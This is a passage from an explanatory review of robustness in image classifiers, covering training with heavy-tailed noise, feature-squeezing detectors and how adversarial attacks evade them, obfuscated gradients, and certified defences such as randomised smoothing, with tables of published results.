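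Gaussian noise rarely changes a value by many times its typical amount. Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023), in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, tried noise in which extreme changes are common. They drew it from the symmetric α-stable family, which they define through its characteristic function,

φ(t) = exp(−γ|t|^α),

where γ sets the spread and α, between 0 and 2, sets how often extreme values occur. At α = 2 the noise is Gaussian. At α = 1 it follows the Cauchy distribution, whose extremes are so frequent that it has no finite variance.

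Clipping makes heavy-tailed noise resemble a mixture of mild noise and salt-and-pepper specks. With Cauchy noise at γ = 0.1, half of the values change by less than 0.1, but about 13% of mid-grey values become fully black or white. With Gaussian noise of the same median size, fewer than 0.1% of mid-grey values become fully black or white.

For CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues trained a small ResNet on the clean pictures plus noisy copies. The mixture in the table includes noise at six values of α, from 0.9 to 2.

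| Training noise | CIFAR-10-C average | Impulse noise | Defocus blur | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 49.1% | 66.9% | 33.4% |
| Gaussian | 65.3% | 63.0% | 64.7% | 58.3% |
| Cauchy | 68.9% | 75.6% | 69.4% | 66.6% |
| Mixture | 68.5% | 74.2% | 70.3% | 65.5% |

Training with Cauchy noise was 12.6 points better than training with Gaussian noise against impulse noise. Some of this advantage again comes from overlap between the training and test noise, because clipped Cauchy noise contains many black and white values. Overlap doesn't explain the gains on blur, which suggest a wider benefit. However, Yuan and colleagues tested the method only on small images and short time series, not on ImageNet, and the best γ varied between datasets.

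### ImageNet results from 2026

Two studies from 2026 fine-tuned pretrained networks on ImageNet, and both found less transfer or smaller gains than the 2020 experiments. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a base-sized vision transformer on 10,000 pictures with either Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, although the corruptions are random. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%, and training on noise likewise raised accuracy on noisy pictures. Training on one corruption had almost no effect on accuracy for the other.

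This conflicts with the gains on blur that Rusak and colleagues found, but the experiments differ. The transformer trained for at most ten passes over 10,000 pictures, a tiny fraction of the training in 2020. Its strongest noise had σ = 0.26, about half of the best value for ResNet-50. The test used only 1,000 pictures, so it could easily miss a gain of one or two points. It also compared noise with blur and did not measure transfer from Gaussian to salt-and-pepper noise.

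Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, alternated clean and noisy training instead of mixing both in each batch. They made one pass over noisy pictures after every five passes over clean ones. Clean and noisy pictures can produce updates of very different sizes, so they scaled the noisy updates to 0.4 times the size of the last clean ones. The table gives averages over five runs.

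| Network | Noise in fine-tuning | Clean error | mCE | mCE without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 25.8 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Gaussian | 25.5 | 88.2 | 87.2 |
| ResNet-50 | salt-and-pepper | 25.1 | 87.3 | 86.2 |
| Vision transformer | none | 20.1 | 69.5 | 67.2 |
| Vision transformer | Gaussian | 19.5 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| Vision transformer | salt-and-pepper | 20.0 | 67.7 | 65.7 |

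Salt-and-pepper noise worked better for ResNet-50 and Gaussian noise for the transformer. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that salt-and-pepper noise makes a convolutional network rely less on single pixels, while Gaussian noise makes a transformer rely more on local detail. They base this on maps of the areas the networks respond to in a few pictures, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

The scores for ResNet-50 are much worse than the usual mCE of 76.7, so they can be compared only with other scores in the table. The two mCE columns imply that salt-and-pepper training lowered ResNet-50's average score on the three noise corruptions only from about 93 to about 92, a surprisingly small gain. In the 2020 experiments, Gaussian training had cut it from about 82 to 46. The network probably learned too little from the noise, because only one pass in six included it and the updates during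 that pass were smaller. Tests on CIFAR-100 support this explanation, since more frequent noise and unscaled updates made the network more robust to corruption, though they tended to raise its clean error.

Wiemann and colleagues also work out what the noise does to training. If L is the loss and the noise has density p, the average loss on noisy pictures is approximately

L + p · Σ (½ − xᵢ) · ∂L/∂xᵢ + (p/2) · Σ (½ − xᵢ + xᵢ²) · ∂²L/∂xᵢ².

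The derivative ∂L/∂xᵢ measures how fast the loss changes with colour value xᵢ, and the second derivative measures how sharply the loss curves. Gaussian noise adds only a curvature term to the average loss, (σ²/2) · Σ ∂²L/∂xᵢ². Salt-and-pepper noise adds a further term, which can be read as a penalty on sensitivity to high-contrast values.

The formula does not fully support that interpretation. The factor ½ − xᵢ points towards mid-grey, so the term measures how the loss changes when the picture loses contrast. The term can be negative, and then it rewards sensitivity instead of penalising it. The approximation also omits terms proportional to p², which are small for sparse specks but not at the study's highest density of 0.65, where p² is about 0.42.

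## Input preprocessing against deliberately chosen perturbations

Filters and noise training work because random noise behaves predictably over thousands of colour values. A 3 × 3 median filter, for example, rarely fails at a noise density of 10%, because five specks of the same colour seldom fall in one window by chance. But someone who chooses where the specks go can put five black ones in the same window, and the filter will output black there.

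An attacker can cause errors without adding specks. A filter m followed by a classifier f is itself a classifier, f(m(x)), with its own errors. Suppose the filter averages each 3 × 3 neighbourhood and the classifier is linear. Averaging is also linear, so the combination still has a flat decision boundary. If the classifier's weights vary independently from pixel to pixel, averaging reduces ‖w‖ to a third. The nearest error is then three times as far away, provided the clean picture keeps its score. In the earlier example, with 1% errors under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, the distance would grow from 0.23 to 0.70. That is still tiny compared with the distance of 61 that random salt-and-pepper noise at 10% moves a picture.

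### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues used filters to detect attacks, in a method called feature squeezing. The classifier labels each picture before and after filtering, and the system rejects the picture if the two predictions differ too much. Filtering should undo a finely tuned perturbation but barely change the prediction for an ordinary photograph.

Let g(x) be the classifier's list of probabilities for all categories. The score is the sum of the absolute differences,

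score = Σ | g(x) − g(filtered x) |.

The score is 0 if the predictions before and after filtering are identical, and 2 if the classifier is certain of one category before filtering and of another afterwards. With several filters, the system uses the highest score.

Besides median filters and non-local means, Xu and colleagues reduced the bit depth, which means rounding every colour value to one of a few levels. With i bits per value, the rule is

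new value = round( (2ⁱ − 1) · x ) / (2ⁱ − 1).

Rounding pixel values to four bits leaves 16 levels, about 0.067 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Rounding to four bits lowered MobileNet's accuracy on clean photographs by 1.7 points, while rounding to five bits lowered it by only 0.3. Rounding can't remove salt-and-pepper noise, because black and white are among the remaining levels at every bit depth.

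The team attacked MobileNet on the first 100 ImageNet photographs that it labelled correctly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every value by the same small amount, and the basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this in smaller steps. DeepFool searches for a misclassified image at a small ℓ2 distance from the original. Three attacks by Carlini and Wagner limit the largest single change, the ℓ2 distance and the number of changed pixels, respectively. The team ran each of these three with two target labels, so the table gives average accuracies and the range of detection rates.

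| Attack | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, 4 bits | Accuracy, 2 × 2 median | Successful attacks detected, three filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1% | 5% | 22% | 43% |
| BIM | 0% | 4% | 28% | 64% |
| DeepFool | 11% | 44% | 72% | 79% |
| Carlini–Wagner, largest change | 0% | 72.5% | 78% | 98–100% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 distance | 6.5% | 83% | 82.5% | 92–100% |
| Carlini–Wagner, few pixels | 0% | 52.5% | 85% | 98–100% |

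The median filter did best against the attack that changed only 0.3% to 0.5% of pixels, or roughly 150 to 250. An attacker limited to a few pixels gains most by changing each one a lot, so the perturbation looks like sparse salt-and-pepper noise. A median filter removes this kind of noise, while rounding leaves it in place.

Detection was weakest for FGSM and BIM. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks make larger changes than the filters can undo, but their measurements don't fit this well. BIM changed pixel values by at most 0.004 and the whole image by 1.4 in ℓ2 distance. One Carlini–Wagner attack made larger changes, up to 0.010 and 1.9 on the same measures, yet the system detected it every time.

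The rounding result has another possible explanation. FGSM changed each value by about 0.008. With levels 0.067 apart, about 12% of the values cross a rounding threshold and jump a whole level, while the rest round to the same level, so the average change is still about 0.008. Because FGSM sets the direction of every change to harm the classifier, the effects of these thousands of jumps add up.

Xu and colleagues' best detector for ImageNet combined five-bit rounding, a 2 × 2 median filter and non-local means. They set its threshold at 1.21 so that it rejected no more than 5% of the clean pictures used for tuning. On the other pictures, it detected 85.94% of successful attacks and rejected 8.33% of the clean ones. The median filter alone detected 81.6% of successful attacks. All the attacked pictures were versions of the same 100 photographs, so these rates are less certain than the number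 of pictures suggests.

The false alarms would be a problem for a large service. If one upload in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would reject about 83 harmless pictures for every attack uploaded, and only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The tests included only clean and attacked pictures, not pictures with accidental salt-and-pepper noise. Median filtering can change the prediction for these pictures too, so the detector would probably reject many of them.

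### When the attacker knows about the filters

In these tests, the attacker knew everything about the classifier but didn't know the system also filtered the pictures. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) distinguish between attackers with no, limited and perfect knowledge of a detector. The 86% applies only to attackers with no knowledge. The review also cites an earlier study in which Carlini and colleagues defeated all ten detectors they examined.

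Xu and colleagues tested an attacker with full knowledge on MNIST's handwritten digits, using an attack that another team had developed against an earlier version of feature squeezing. The attack succeeded on 68% of the digits when it could change pixel values without limit, although many of the altered digits looked suspicious or unreadable. It succeeded on 1% when each pixel value could change by at most 0.3.

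They then made the rounding threshold random, which lowered the attack's success rate without a limit from 68% to 17%. An attack that anticipated the randomness by taking three possible thresholds into account raised the rate to 46.5%.

MNIST is also an unusually easy case for the defence. Its digits are almost entirely black and white, so rounding to one bit hardly changes the prediction for a clean digit, and the detector can reject any input scoring above 0.0029. The ImageNet threshold is more than 400 times as high, so an informed attacker would have much more room to stay below it. Xu and colleagues give no detection rate for informed attackers on ImageNet because they had no suitable version of non-local means for running the attack there.

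### Transformations that hide the gradient

Other defences change the picture and use the label the classifier then gives it. JPEG compression discards some small changes. Total-variance minimisation replaces the picture with a similar one that has smaller differences between neighbouring values. Random resizing slightly changes the picture's size and adds a border at random, so the attacker can't know exactly what the classifier will receive.

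Preprocessing can defeat an attack even when the classifier still misclassifies images close to the original. Many attacks rely on the gradient, which is how quickly the loss changes with each colour value. Rounding the colour values makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same. Random resizing changes the gradient at every attempt. Either effect can make the attack miss those misclassified images.

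In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They defeated seven with attacks that didn't rely on the defences' misleading gradients. Several of the defences had made errors harder to find without removing them.

Defences that add random noise inside the network often have the same weakness, according to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Researchers had begun to check new defences for five typical signs of hidden gradients. Popovic and colleagues warn that a defence can show none of these signs and still owe its apparent robustness to a hidden gradient.

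*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes how these failures made researchers sceptical of new defences. It calls adversarial training the simplest way to achieve a measurable improvement.

### Gaussian noise as a check on defences

Ford and colleagues showed the weakness of such defences without designing a new attack. They added Gaussian noise to ImageNet pictures and measured the accuracy of classifiers with six kinds of published defence, including bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, total-variance minimisation and random resizing with padding. For comparison, they also tested a network trained on Gaussian noise. They ran ten trials for every measurement. None of the defences improved accuracy under noise.

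The formula for a flat decision boundary shows why this is informative. In the earlier example, a defence that doubled the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.46 would reduce the error rate under noise from 1% to about two in a million. Real decision boundaries are curved, but a defence that moved errors much farther away in most directions should still noticeably reduce the error rate under noise. Gaussian noise also doesn't use the gradient, so hiding the gradient can't improve the result.

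However, the check can't prove that a defence is useless. The adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small chosen changes but did badly in noise. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the study by Rusak and colleagues likewise withstood a weak attack far better than the ordinary network but was only about half as accurate under impulse noise.

Passing the check doesn't prove that a defence works against an attacker, because the check measures average accuracy. A filter designed for Gaussian noise could raise that average and still leave a misclassified image close to every picture. Ford and colleagues didn't test a median filter or feature squeezing as a detector, so their result doesn't show how either performs. The check is most useful as a quick warning, because it requires only adding noise and counting correct labels.

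### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but it comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows the whole system. The method classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the label that occurs most often. If f is the original classifier and ε is Gaussian noise of strength σ, the smoothed label is the category c with the highest probability

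P( f(x + ε) = c ).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the picture before this vote can change. Let p now stand for the probability of the winning label instead of the noise density. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed label. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. This simplified bound assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single rival. If the strongest rival has a smaller probability q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is larger.

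The proof looks for the classifier that would lose the most votes. Among all classifiers that give the winning label a probability of p around x, the worst one for a perturbation δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the attack, its winning label still has the probability

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This classifier's share of the vote stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p), and every other classifier with the same p keeps at least as large a share. The formula is the same as for the flat boundary in the geometric account, where it only estimated the distance to a network's nearest error. Here it gives a guaranteed minimum distance to any input that changes the vote's result, whatever the shape of the network's boundary.

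At σ = 0.25, a noisy copy of a 224 × 224 picture lies about 97 units from the original, while the guarantee covers deliberately chosen changes of about half a unit. The random changes are large enough to mask the chosen one.

The classifier has to label these noisy copies correctly, so Cohen and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 for each value of σ, using Gaussian noise at that level. They measured certified accuracy on 500 pictures. This is the share of pictures with a correct label and a guaranteed radius at least as large as the one in the first column.

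| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | σ as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 labels about 76% of clean photographs correctly, so even the mildest noise setting lowers accuracy by about 9 points. Stronger noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy further.

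The σ = 0.50 in the third row is probably a misprint for 1.00. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower bound on p from 100,000 noisy copies, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the method can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.50 that is 1.9, less than the 2.0 in the table. If σ was 1.00, the accuracy without an attack would be 44%.

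Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, so the full validation set of 50,000 pictures would take about 64 days on one graphics card. Labelling a picture without calculating a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. This reached 65% accuracy at σ = 0.25, but the system declined to answer for 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined for 1%. An attacker can prevent the system from answering by making the vote close enough.

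The guarantee also barely applies to ordinary salt-and-pepper noise. One speck changes a mid-grey colour value by 0.5, so a radius of 0.58 covers one speck anywhere in the picture but not two. A radius of 3 covers 35 specks, whereas random noise at a density of 10% changes about 15,000 values.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) combined smoothing with adversarial training, which raised the certified accuracy of a ResNet-50 at a radius of about 0.5 from 49% to 56%. Current networks may do better than these 2019 figures.

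### A denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier

Training a separate classifier for every noise strength is expensive, and it isn't possible with a closed service. Denoised smoothing places a denoiser D between the noise and an existing classifier, and takes the vote over

f( D(x + ε) ).

The theorem holds for any classifier, so it applies to D and f treated as one classifier. The radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p), with p measured after denoising. A better denoiser helps because the classifier then labels more of the noisy copies correctly.

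Diffusion models suit this purpose because they learn to remove Gaussian noise of known strength. With α_t as the share of the picture's variance left at step t, the right step is the one where

√( (1 − α_t) / α_t ) = σ,

with σ measured on the diffusion model's own colour scale. The system multiplies the noisy picture by √α_t and can then estimate the clean picture in a single denoising pass.

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, describe this pairing of noise and denoising networks as a recent line of work, but warn that denoising networks are themselves vulnerable to attack. This vulnerability doesn't invalidate the guarantee in denoised smoothing, because the measured p already includes the denoiser's mistakes. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since each of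 the thousands of copies has to pass through both networks.

### Guarantees for a limited number of changes

An ℓ2 radius is poorly suited to an attacker who can change a few values by any amount. Against such an attacker, the vote can use noise that replaces values instead of adding to them, such as salt-and-pepper noise, which completely hides each value it replaces.

Suppose the noise leaves each colour value unchanged with probability s, and an attacker alters k values. The noise hides all k alterations with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, and the classifier then receives exactly the same picture as without the attack. The winning label can therefore lose at most 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ of its probability, and the vote is safe if

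p − ( 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ ) > 1/2.

With salt-and-pepper noise at a density of 90%, s is 0.1. If p = 0.99, the attacker can set any six colour values to anything without changing the result. But the classifier would have to recognise 99% of the noisy copies with only a tenth of their values intact, which is very hard on ImageNet. At a density of 80% and the same p, the bound guarantees the result against changes to only three values.

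*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) develops more exact guarantees for discrete noise. It applies them to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at five noise settings and compares the guaranteed accuracy with that of Gaussian smoothing.

### Noise combined with bilateral filtering

Stalder and colleagues tested a method that needs much less computation, which adds Gaussian noise once and then applies a bilateral filter several times. A bilateral filter averages neighbouring pixels but gives more weight to those with similar values, so it smooths surfaces without blurring edges. It works poorly against salt-and-pepper noise because a speck differs so much from its neighbours that the filter treats it almost like an edge and leaves it in place.

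They argue from geometry that noise and filters fail against different arrangements of misclassified pictures. Adding noise is likely to move a picture out of a thin region of errors, but not out of a large, compact one. A filter pulls a changed picture back towards ordinary pictures, so it works only when the errors lie far from the clean picture.

For each kind of preprocessing, a small convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with that preprocessing in place. The first two attacks could change each value by at most 0.03, and the second was designed for defences that use randomness. The third had an ℓ2 limit of 0.51.

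| Preprocessing | Clean | Standard attack | Attack allowing for randomness | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 54.1% |

The filter alone gave little protection against the two attacks with the 0.03 limit, but it helped more when applied after the noise. Accuracy with noise and filtering fell from 36.5% to 18.9% when the attack took the randomness into account.

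Stalder and colleagues also added the preprocessing to large, adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, their best network reached 74.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, compared with 73.71% for the previous best network. Under a stronger version of AutoAttack that allows for randomness, the new network reached 73.00%. This is the fairer figure to compare with 73.71%, since the earlier network isn't random, and it shows no lead for the new network. However, the new network needed only about 35% as much computation for training. The gain is clearer when the preprocessing is added to the same network, as with one medium-sized network that improved from 64.4% to 70.9% under the stronger attack.

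Some of the gain may still come from hidden gradients, as Stalder and colleagues suspect for larger perturbations. Their preprocessing still improved accuracy, though by less, against an attack they designed to get around the filter's effect on the gradient. This is better evidence than a standard attack alone, but unlike randomised smoothing, the preprocessing offers no guarantee against untried attacks.

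Most of these tests used CIFAR-10. On Imagenet10, a small ImageNet-style dataset, the preprocessing again helped against every attack tested, but Gaussian noise of σ ≈ 0.32 without the filter worked nearly as well.
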